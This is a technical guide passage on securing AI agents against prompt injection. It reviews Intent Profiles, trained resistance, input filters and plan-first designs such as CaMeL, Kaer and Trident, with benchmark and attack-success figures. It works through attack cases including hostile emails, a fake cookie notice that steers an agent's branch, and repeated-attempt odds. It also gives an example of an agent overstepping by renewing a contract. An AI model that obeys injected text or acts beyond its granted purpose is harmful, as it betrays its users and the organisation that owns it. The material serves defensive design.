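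Access should also shrink over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of the agent's lasting identity, and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) shows that this is awkward because the permissions an agent needs change between tasks. An agent that summarises the open issues of one code repository needs two read-only tools. A token restricted to reading that repository would have prevented the attack discussed in the paper, but the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires write permission.

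An agent's purpose is also needed to rule out some actions that its caps and permissions allow. OpenAI's enterprise guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and amount are within its limits, but the renewal is wrong because it commits the company to a contract and nobody gave the agent that job.

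### Writing a purpose that can be checked

"Buy office supplies efficiently" gives a reviewer almost nothing to test. A checkable purpose says what the agent may do, what it must never do, how much and for how long, when it stops, and who can change any of this. For the purchasing agent, it could read as follows:

| Part | Wording | What enforces or checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tasks | Order office supplies from approved suppliers, taking the cheapest offer that meets the specification | Software compares each order with the quotes on file |
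| Forbidden acts | Signing contracts, starting subscriptions, adding suppliers | The agent has no tools for these, and the ordering system rejects subscriptions |
| Limits | £500 an order and £3,000 a month, until 31 March | The payment system keeps the totals and the date |
| Stopping condition | Stop when the requested items are on order, or when fewer than three suppliers have quoted | Software ends the run and notifies the manager |
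| Authority to change it | The purchasing manager only, by editing the master file | The agent can read the file but cannot write to it |

Each line gives ordinary software or a reviewer something definite to look for. A later section, "Labelling data and checking each action", describes the software that applies such rules to individual actions.

The last line matters most against slow hijacking. When the supplier in the earlier example wrote that repeat purchases needed no fresh quotes, it was trying to change the agent's purpose. With a master file, that message has no authority, and an order without three quotes breaks a written rule regardless of what is in the agent's notes.

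### Microsoft's Intent Profile

Most organisations have never written a purpose this explicitly. The relevant rules lie scattered across company policies, job descriptions and the agent's configuration. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft study from November 2026, used a language model to extract them into an "Intent Profile" with five parts:

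- **Purpose:** the agent's mission and what counts as success.
- **Function:** the tasks and workflows it may carry out.
- **Tools:** which tools it may use, under what conditions and with what parameters.
- **Data:** which sources it may use and for what purposes.
- **Boundary:** what it must not do, and when it must refuse, redirect or escalate.

The rules in the agent's profile come from the organisation, the role the agent fills, and its developer. The organisation's rules outrank the role's, which outrank the developer's. A lower source may fill in what a higher one leaves open but can't permit what the higher one forbids. If company policy bans new contracts without a signature from legal, for example, a developer's instruction to "keep subscriptions active" doesn't override it. The user's request isn't part of this ranking, because the user may be mistaken or hostile. Instead, it is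 judged against the profile.

The study defines intent drift formally. Let P be the profile, aₜ what the agent does at step t, and hₜ the context at that step. C(aₜ, hₜ, P) equals 1 if the behaviour fits the profile in that context and 0 if it does not. A run τ shows drift if at least one step fails:

Drift(τ, P) ⟺ ∃t : C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 0

An attack that the agent ignores is therefore not drift. Behaviour includes changes to memory, so saving a false company policy can count as drift before the agent acts on it. The definition works less well for gradual changes in which each step looks acceptable. For example, it can detect favouritism towards a supplier only if the profile has a rule about choosing suppliers or the context at each step includes enough past orders to show the pattern. In practice nobody can compute C exactly, so Copty and colleagues used language models to approximate it.

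#### Sorting requests

They first tested whether a profile helps a classifier categorize requests. Their benchmark sorts 887 artificial interactions with 35 agents into four classes. Benign requests fit the agent's purpose, out-of-scope requests fall outside it but come from users who mean no harm, abusive requests deliberately put the agent to another use, and malicious requests contain an attack.

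The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of a classifier's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the true cases it finds). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A classifier with 90% precision that finds only 10% of cases has an F1 of 18%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the four classes.

| What the classifier saw | Macro-F1 | Benign | Out of scope | Abusive | Malicious |
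|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interaction only | 43% | 60% | 2% | 70% | 41% |
| Also the raw policies and configuration | 45% | 64% | 8% | 57% | 50% |
| The interaction and the Intent Profile | 79% | 82% | 76% | 86% | 72% |

The raw policies barely helped, even though the profile was derived from the information in them. Without the profile, the classifier mostly labelled out-of-scope requests as benign. The profile improved on the raw policies by 34 points (95% confidence interval 29.5 to 39.0). On the simpler question of whether a request was malicious, the profile-based classifier scored 72%, compared with 36.8% for PIGuard, a specialised injection detector.

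These figures probably overstate the method's performance. Language models wrote the interactions, and MAI-Thinking-1 both screened them for the benchmark and extracted the profiles. A manual review found 98 of 100 samples correctly labelled, but real company policies are longer and messier than the short summaries in the test.

#### Detecting hijacked runs

A second experiment used AgentDojo, an outside benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, travel, banking and Slack tasks. It produced 10,536 usable runs, and a software check found that 2,480 attacks had achieved their aim. Four monitors then read the finished runs and gave each a suspicion score between 0 and 1. One was AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request (described in "Auditing the agent for drift").

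The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen hijacked run a higher score than a randomly chosen run that was not hijacked. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the other columns, any monitor score above 0.5 counts as an alarm.

| Monitor | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% |
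| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Raw configuration | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% | 78.2% |
| Record of the run only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |

The profile-based monitor ranked runs best, as measured by AUROC, but AlignmentCheck was much better at the fixed threshold. At these rates, the profile-based monitor would catch about 50 more of the 2,480 hijacked runs than AlignmentCheck but raise over 600 more false alarms. A team has reason to prefer the profile-based monitor if it can tune the threshold on its own data, but not if it will use the default. The AUROC comparison may also be slightly unfair to AlignmentCheck, because the researchers altered it to produce a score instead of its usual yes-or-no answer.

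Only 97 of the runs contained no attack, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms during ordinary work. The agent and all the monitors ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Every attack was a prompt injection within a single task, so the results don't show that a profile detects goal hijacking over months.

#### Preventing unwanted behaviour

The third experiment used the profile to change what the agent received. In one version, a model rewrote or blocked requests and tool results that did not fit the profile. The researchers compared this with DataFilter, which strips injected instructions from data. In the other version, they added the profile's limits to the system prompt and compared this with PPA and a format based on StruQ, which both mark off untrusted text. The agent succeeded if it fully completed a benign request or fully refused any other.

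| Protection | Malicious | Abusive | Out of scope | Benign | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 85% | 49% | 97% | 69% |
| DataFilter | 66% | 90% | 67% | 90% | 78% |
| Rewriting with the profile | 66% | 96% | 85% | 91% | 85% |
| PPA | 62% | 94% | 72% | 97% | 81% |
| StruQ-style format | 64% | 91% | 67% | 97% | 80% |
| Profile in the system prompt | 64% | 96% | 77% | 94% | 83% |

The profile mainly helped agents stay within their job. It did no better than the best alternative against outright attacks, about a third of which still succeeded. The agents' responses were simulated, and another model graded them with 95% accuracy on a reviewed sample. A written purpose is worth having, but the designer still needs hard limits on the agent's reach for the attacks that succeed.

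### The cost of a narrow purpose, and the gaps in it

With the rewriting method, the share of benign requests that succeeded fell from 97% to 91%. That drop may be acceptable for an agent that pays suppliers but irritating for one that looks up opening hours. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a similar drawback of permissions that expire after each task. Much of an agent's value lies in recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day, and that value is lost if the agent has to ask for access each time.

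Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose limiting the agent's ability to perform arbitrary tasks, which Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, calls realistic but unpopular. OpenAI warns that if excessive limits keep users from getting legitimate work done, they may turn to tools with less oversight. A sensible compromise is to start with a narrow purpose, count wrongly refused requests as carefully as blocked attacks, and widen the purpose when the evidence supports it. Several narrow agents may also serve users better than one broad agent, if the designer checks them together.

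Even a carefully written purpose will have gaps. Copty and colleagues assume that the policies behind a profile are authentic, but not that they are complete. In OpenAI's subscription example, an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask, and conventional software would stop because no rule covered it. An agent may reason that the renewal helps with its task and go ahead. The safest default is therefore to treat any consequential action that the purpose doesn't mention as forbidden until the owner decides.

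The refusal should state which limit blocked the request, so the owner can tell a missing rule from an attack. If the request is legitimate, the owner can grant a one-off exception with an expiry date or amend the master file. The agent should not record the exception in its own notes as a new rule, because an attacker could then turn one approval into a standing policy.

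## Using trained resistance and input filters

Even an agent with a narrow purpose and few tools has to read text from strangers. Developers train the model to ignore instructions planted in that text, and they also try to catch those instructions with a filter in front of the model. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) calls these model-level and text-level defences. System-level defences instead examine what the agent does.

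### Early training methods

The first attacks took little skill. OpenAI says an attacker could add a direct instruction to a Wikipedia article, and models that read the article would often follow the instruction because their training had not prepared them for hostile text.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user, and the user above tool results and other outside text. They trained a model to follow instructions from lower-ranked sources when these were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as though the instructions were absent when they conflicted. This training doesn't guarantee that the model will always follow the ranking. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests on GPT-4o-mini in which existing attacks scored 0.68 on one benchmark and 0.75 on another, on a scale from 0 (no attack works) to 1 (every attack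 works).

StruQ, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley developed in the same year, gives instructions and data separate channels:

1. Software in front of the model puts the developer's instruction in one field and the data in another, using reserved tokens to mark the fields.
2. It deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't fake a boundary.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on examples with instructions planted in the data field. The correct answer always responds to the instruction field alone.

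This resembles a parameterised query, but a database parser enforces its boundary, whereas StruQ's model has only learned to respect one.

SecAlign, from Berkeley and Meta, replaced the third step with preference training. Each example has an input x that contains an injection, a preferred answer y₊ that does what the user asked, and a rejected answer y₋ that obeys the injection. Training minimises this loss:

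L = −log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At first the ratio π/π₀ is 1 for both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with β = 0.1. SecAlign trains the model on answers to avoid as well as good ones, whereas StruQ uses only good answers.

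The reported attack success rates for both methods were near zero, but both methods later failed against attackers who optimised their text to defeat them. The section "Testing the design against attackers who adapt" covers this problem.

### Training against an automated attacker

AI labs now train models against attacks generated by other models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which OpenAI uses to strengthen a model's resistance while preserving its ability to finish legitimate tasks. Preserving that ability matters because a model that refused every document containing a command would resist every injection but be useless for most office work.

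A model may also learn to resist the attacker it trained against but remain weak against others. OpenAI checks for this in its fixed tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get harmful help from a model, by taking half of the prompts from an attacker it kept out of training. A designer should ask whether an injection score also comes from a test that includes an attacker kept out of training.

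### What the system cards measure

A system card is the safety report that a lab publishes with a model. OpenAI's cards separate "direct" attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, from "indirect" attacks, in which an attacker uses outside content to try to redirect the agent. Only indirect attacks are prompt injection in the sense used here. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but failed more often when attacks came through tools and external content.

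Results also depend on the test. An older OpenAI test placed known attacks in the output of connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported a perfect score for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. OpenAI has since dropped it because recent models score at or near the maximum, and now uses GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect ones, up from 96.23%.

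That score does not carry over to other models in the same family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a failure rate of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, nearly 14 times Astra's.

OpenAI's injection score is an average per query. Anthropic's system cards also show how often an attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, Narisetty and colleagues cite a test in coding environments with Shade, an adaptive attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model's successor, VentureBeat reports the results Anthropic published in February 2026.

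| Model and setting | Success at one attempt | Success after more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63.0% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, constrained coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% after 200 |

The two settings for Opus 4.6 differ in more than the interface, but the gap in results is large enough to affect design decisions. If an agent can do its job through a few structured tools, the designer has good reason not to let it click around a screen. The extra safeguards helped, but attackers still succeeded in more than half of cases.

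In coding tests of later Claude models, adaptive attacks still succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario (Digital Applied, 2026). The 0% for Opus 4.6 may come from a different test, so these figures don't show whether the later models are more or less resistant. Models also rank differently on different tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, which performs comparably to Fable 5 on these tests, had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark. On coding and computer-use tests, however, it scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

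GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since succeeded the models in these tests, and a designer shouldn't assume that they would score the same. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found regressions in its new models' resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks are a different kind of attack from prompt injection, but an upgrade that weakens resistance to one could also weaken resistance to the other. The team should rerun its own injection tests whenever it changes the model.

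### How repetition changes the odds

The results for Opus 4.5 make it possible to work out what repeated attempts do. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ:

- After 10 attempts: 1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38%
- After 100 attempts: 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The measured success rates were 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred, so the attempts were correlated. An attack that had already failed several times was less likely to succeed on the next try. The model withstood all ten attempts in 66.4% of cases and all hundred in 37.0%. In about 44% of the cases where the first ten attempts failed (1 − 37.0/66.4), one of the next 90 succeeded. That is roughly 0.65% per attempt, compared with 4.7% for the first.

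A simple explanation that fits these numbers well is that the model never gives way in 37% of cases, while in the other 63% each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding. The success rates would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34.1% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Other mixtures could also fit three data points, but if something like this is true, persistence is useless against some tasks and almost certain to succeed against others. The designer can't tell in advance which kind of task the agent has.

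Attackers can also try many times with little effort, by sending many emails or by planting text on many pages and waiting for agents to read it. Blocking a sender after a failed attempt helps against careless attackers, but others can test their attacks privately on the same commercial model the agent uses and send only the version that worked.

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's averages. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred would have about a 19% chance of at least one success at a failure rate of 0.21% per query, and about a 95% chance at GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%. Correlation between attempts would probably make the true chances lower.

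### What input filters catch

An input filter scans each email, web page or tool result before the agent reads it. Many filters are small models trained on examples of injections. They score the text, and the software blocks anything above a threshold. Other filters use a second language model to judge the text, although Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attacker can inject instructions into that model too.

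A third type looks inside the agent's own model. Attention Tracker, for example, checks whether the model's attention has moved from the original instruction to something in the data. Narisetty and colleagues report that it separated attacks from clean text perfectly on standard benchmarks, with an AUROC of 1.00, but missed 69% of the attacks in another benchmark.

A filter that looks for suspicious meaning can miss payloads that are hard to see, such as text in unusual encodings or instructions hidden in images. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 attack papers, and 27 of them studied such payloads. Fourteen of the 37 used automated search to find effective wording, while developers still tested their defences mainly on hand-written templates.

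Persuasive attacks are even harder to filter, since they may have nothing to disguise. OpenAI says that such filters, which it calls "AI firewalling", do not usually catch fully developed attacks. A real personnel department might write something much like the restructuring email described earlier, which asked the reader to finalise role descriptions and coordinate with the finance team. The email also claimed that the user's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles, and asked for an employee's name and address to be sent to a "compliance validation system".

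To recognise the deception, a filter would need information about whether last Thursday's meeting took place, whether the company has such a system, and what the user had authorised. This is why OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie. Giving the filter access to the user's calendar and company records would help, but then another model would process private data alongside the attacker's text.

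False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 documents contain an injection, and a filter catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean ones. The filter raises about 109 alarms, of which only nine are genuine.

### Whether to trust the rest of a caught document

Suppose a supplier's email triggers an alarm, and a reviewer confirms that it contains a hidden instruction to approve the supplier's invoices. Even if the software deletes the instruction, the agent should not rely on the email for any fact that affects a decision, because the same person probably wrote the prices and delivery dates. Similarly, deleting only the request for data from the restructuring email would leave the false claim about authorisation in place.

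Some documents, such as product pages with customer reviews, have many authors, so one hostile review is little evidence that the others are dishonest. The agent cannot reliably tell where each review ends by reading the page, because an attacker can imitate the end of one review and the start of another. If the software that fetches the page receives each review as a separate record with a known author, it can remove the hostile review and keep the rest. Otherwise, it should treat the whole page as suspect.

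Automatically deleting flagged documents would give attackers a new way to manipulate agents. A dishonest supplier could post an obvious injection on a rival's public question page so that purchasing agents discard the rival's cheaper offer. It is safer to set the document aside, notify a person, and get the missing facts from another source, such as a price list on file. In the meantime, the agent should not save anything from the document in its notes. If the task requires following the document's instructions, as when installing software from a setup file, the agent should stop the task.

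### What this layer adds to a design

Trained resistance stops most of the attacks that reach a good model. OpenAI says that most known attempts to make ChatGPT leak information from a conversation fail because its training leads it to refuse. That claim covers only known attacks, so it may overstate how well the training works. As a backup, OpenAI uses a check called Safe Url, which detects when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. With better training, users see fewer of these prompts, but the check still has to work when an attack has completely fooled the model.

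Filters use comparatively few resources. Wang and colleagues found text-level defences efficient, whereas some checks on the agent's actions raised resource use to as much as three times the baseline. A filter is a sensible first screen for crude attacks, as long as nobody gives the agent wider access because of it.

Training may be more effective when the model's task is narrow. Xiang and colleagues argue that it is easier to make a model robust for a single judgement on structured input than for any task on any text. For instance, a judge might see only the name and source of a package that a coding agent wants to install, and decide whether the request fits the task. It would never read the web page that recommended the package. Some cases would be ambiguous even for a perfect model, because a malicious package can look relevant and the user's request may not settle whether to install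 it.

Neither training nor filtering guarantees protection against a one-shot attack, since both depend on a model's judgement of text the attacker wrote. They protect less well against slow attacks. A message such as "Our deliveries have been the most punctual" contains no instruction for the model to ignore and nothing for a filter to flag, and how well a model ranks instructions is a poor predictor of whether it will drift from its goal.

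Repeated attempts also increase an attacker's chance of success. If a supplier sent one hostile message on each of 250 working days, and each had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 41%. If the agent saved the result in its notes, a single success could continue to affect its later work.

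## Fixing the plan before untrusted content is read

Trained resistance and filters both rely on a model to judge text that an attacker wrote. A designer can reduce that reliance by having the agent choose its actions before it reads any untrusted content. In an ordinary agent, an injected email can change both the control flow (which actions the agent takes, and in what order) and the data flow (which information each action uses). If the agent derives its control flow from the user's request alone, the email can't add an action, though it can still corrupt the information that the planned actions use.

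### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns based on the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger a consequential action once a model has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the result | Nothing through tool results, since none come back |
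| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
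| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Corrupt values and affect which branch of the program runs |
| Context minimisation | Software turns the user's prompt into a query, then deletes the prompt | Affect the query, but not the wording of the answer |

Suppose a user wants today's schedule sent to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss's address. A hostile calendar invitation can change the body of that email but not its recipient. Map-reduce suits jobs such as finding this month's invoices among many files and sending them to the accounting department. An attacker can get a malicious file treated as an invoice, but that file can't affect how the agent treats the others.

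The safety of a restricted answer depends on its format. A yes-or-no answer leaves no room for an attacker to insert a destructive suggestion, but a format that includes names might. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting untrusted documentation into a formal description of the software's functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that this limit is safe, because an attacker could fit a destructive suggestion into a function name.

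### Willison's two-model design

The dual LLM pattern comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may control it at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

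1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores the text under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

The privileged model receives only the two names, so an instruction in the email can distort the summary but never reaches the model that can use the tools. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

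Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to be complicated to build, and a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The solution also fails when a user pastes a stranger's text into the request.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind later pointed out another gap. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can substitute their own. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model's plan is what the user wanted.

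### How CaMeL runs a plan

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to close that gap. Willison (2025) describes the design's three parts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A planning model uses only the user's request to write a program in a restricted form of Python. The program calls a quarantined model, which has no tools, to read untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program line by line and records which values depend on which others.

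Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay Harlow Paper if its latest email contains an invoice, and otherwise to ask for one. The planning model might write:

```
message = latest_email(sender="orders@harlow.example")
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the invoice details", message, Invoice)
if invoice.found:
    schedule_payment(to=invoice.account, amount=invoice.total)
else:
    send_email(to="orders@harlow.example", body="Please send the invoice.")
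```

The planning model finishes before the interpreter fetches the email, so it never reads the contents of `message`. The quarantined model reads them and must return its answer as an `Invoice`, which has a yes-or-no field, an account number and a total. The interpreter uses the yes-or-no field to pick a branch.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, nothing happens. No line of the program forwards mail, and the quarantined model has no tools. The attacker still has two ways to do harm:

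- **Altering values.** The quarantined model may return the attacker's account number, or a total of £9,000 instead of £900.
- **Steering a branch.** It may report an invoice where there is none, so that the program makes a payment instead of sending a reminder.

CaMeL protects against altered values by tagging each value with where it came from and who may read it. It checks these tags, called capabilities, against a policy before each tool call. For example, a policy could block a payment to an account number that came from an email. "Labelling data and checking each action" explains how such rules work.

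Branches are harder to track. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL can miss a value's dependence on a branch that the program did not take. For example, a program may set `urgent` to false and change it to true only if an email meets some condition. When the email fails the condition, the interpreter never reaches the line that would mark `urgent` as untrusted, so the value still counts as trusted even though the email determined it.

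The planning model also reads the descriptions of its tools, which outsiders may have written. *SPA* (2026) reduces this exposure by having the model first decide which abstract tools the request needs and plan with those. A separate step then matches them to the installed tools, and the system stops if it finds no match.

### What CaMeL costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. They also report that CaMeL blocked every injection of the kind it is designed to stop. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

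The quarantined model does simpler work than the planner, so it can be smaller and cheaper, and may even run on the user's own computer. In that case, the company that supplies the planning model never sees the user's emails. However, Debenedetti and colleagues list the need to write and update security policies among CaMeL's limitations.

Writing the plan as a program also lets software check all of it before any tool runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the program into a map of its possible steps and tests the map against rules about what must happen and in what order. For instance, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval step only when it reached the disconnection, possibly after a long and expensive analysis.

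CaMeLoT finds the problem at the start and shows the planning model the path that breaks the rule, so the model can write a better plan. Replanning at this stage carries little risk of injection because the model hasn't read any outside data yet. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules that can't be checked one action at a time, such as a requirement to resolve every incident ticket eventually. However, it assumes a loop can repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

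### Plans for agents that use a screen

A computer-use agent normally looks at the screen after every action. If its planner must not see the screen, the planner has to anticipate everything that might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write one large program with branches for pop-ups, missing windows and failed clicks. Before each action, the program queries a quarantined model about what is on the screen, checks the answer against an expected condition (such as whether a cookie banner is visible), and picks a branch.

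These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, frontier models kept at most 57% of their performance under this design. Some smaller open models improved their scores by up to 19%, perhaps because having a complete plan helped them more than it constrained them.

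Branch steering, in which an attacker tricks an agent into misusing a step its plan already allows, is a serious problem here. Foerster and colleagues, who coined the term, put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Nearly every browsing plan includes a step that closes cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site without departing from its approved plan. A policy can restrict `send_email` by recipient, but it can't restrict clicks in the same way because the effect of clicking a given point depends on what is on the screen. The researchers tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, then built attacks that exploited weaknesses in each check. This is another reason to give an agent structured tools when the job allows it.

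### When the plan no longer fits

The main objection to a fixed plan is that many real tasks need a new plan halfway through. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. Its plan calls an address beginning `/v1/invoices`, but the service returns the error "410 Gone" because it has replaced that address with `/v2/invoices/search`. Even though there has been no attack, an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failing call or give up. A useful agent would read the current documentation, switch to the new address and adjust the code that handles the reply.

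The planner could have written a branch for this error in advance. That works for a few predictable failures, but not for fixing a program until its tests pass, where each repair determines the next error. Branches also let an attacker influence which of the planned steps run. CaMeL's 77% on AgentDojo is weak evidence about tasks that require replanning, since few of the benchmark's tasks do (discussed further in "Testing the design against attackers who adapt").

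The planner needs an explanation of what went wrong, but that explanation may come from an attacker. Xiang and colleagues accept that ordinary code cannot always distinguish a good change of plan from a bad one. A program can detect that one address has replaced another, but not whether the new one is relevant to the task or a risky new source of data. They would let a model make that judgement, provided it never reads raw text from outside. The model would receive a structured record of the task so far and the proposed change, such as "replace `/v1/invoices` with `/v2/invoices/search` and update the parser", and decide only whether the change is justified.

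They apply the same restriction in two other ways:

- **Stating instructions before following them.** The agent's model repeats every instruction it intends to follow, and software traces each one to the user's request or to an outside source. The system can then block all outside instructions, ask the user about them, or send them to the judging model as structured changes. The agent can also predict, before it opens a source, whether that source ought to contain instructions at all. An installation guide should, but a news article should not.
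- **Writing a check for each response.** If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, a model writes a small program that accepts only a number from the right cell of the results table. Whatever the rest of the page contains, the program ignores it.

Xiang and colleagues concede that relying on a model's judgement rules out a complete guarantee, and aim to block easy attacks and make difficult ones harder. This is a reasonable goal for a general-purpose agent, but their position paper doesn't test the design. The restriction on raw text also leaves a gap, because if the agent found the replacement address in forged documentation, the attacker chose part of what the judge reads. A designer could narrow this gap with a fixed rule that a replacement must be on the same company's server, leaving the model to decide only whether the address is relevant.

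Google uses a looser version of this separation in its Chrome browser. The model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages, which Google acknowledges makes it inherently vulnerable to injection. A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks the planner's output. Google says CaMeL and the two-model design partly inspired the critic, but an injection can still change the plan, so the protection depends on the critic detecting the change.

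### Replanning from restricted feedback

Two systems published in November 2026 let the planner learn from failures without reading about them in an attacker's words. In the design by Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, a planner divides a task among several agents, any of which may be malicious. An agent that fails must choose its reason from a list of 13 conditions, such as "endpoint access denied" or "information not found". The planner receives only the chosen condition and can repair the plan only with seven operations:

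- run a step again
- rewrite its instruction
- change its permissions
- give it to another agent
- insert a step
- remove a step
- change which earlier results a step receives

Finished steps stay as they are, and the new plan must satisfy the same policies as the old one. In the billing example, the agent could report that the address in its instruction doesn't work. The planner would then add a step to find the current address and pass the result to the billing step as data.

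Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks that require replanning, using attacks aimed at the replanning. They compared it with Magentic-One, which has no defence, and ControlValve, which fixes in advance the order in which agents may act.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% |
| Attacks blocked, ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% |
| Attacks blocked, Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% |
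| Tasks completed without attack, ControlValve | 54.3% | 34.3% |
| Tasks completed without attack, Kaer | 64.3% | 65.7% |

Most of the remaining attacks worked because an agent reported success and returned a false or malicious result, which Kaer stores and passes on without checking. The researchers then added a model to check each result, which raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% but meant that a model was again reading the attacker's text.

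A list of failure conditions is not enough when the content determines the work. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a manager forwards a caterer's email and the user tells the agent to do whatever the caterer asks. Nobody can plan that work before opening the email. Trident's planner may therefore query a quarantined model, but it receives an answer only if the possible answers form a fixed, finite list. Each answer counts as log₂(*n*) bits toward a total limit set by the administrator, where *n* is the number of possible answers.

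Asking whether the email contains an invoice gives the planner up to log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information, and asking which of three approved suppliers sent it gives up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the planner also learns whether each of two actions succeeded, that adds up to 2 bits, for a total of about 4.58. However long and persuasive the email is, it can lead to at most 2^4.58 ≈ 24 different courses of action (2 × 3 × 2 × 2). This limit applies when the request, the user's approvals and the models' random choices are all fixed. The computer-checked proof doesn't assume that any of the models behaves well.

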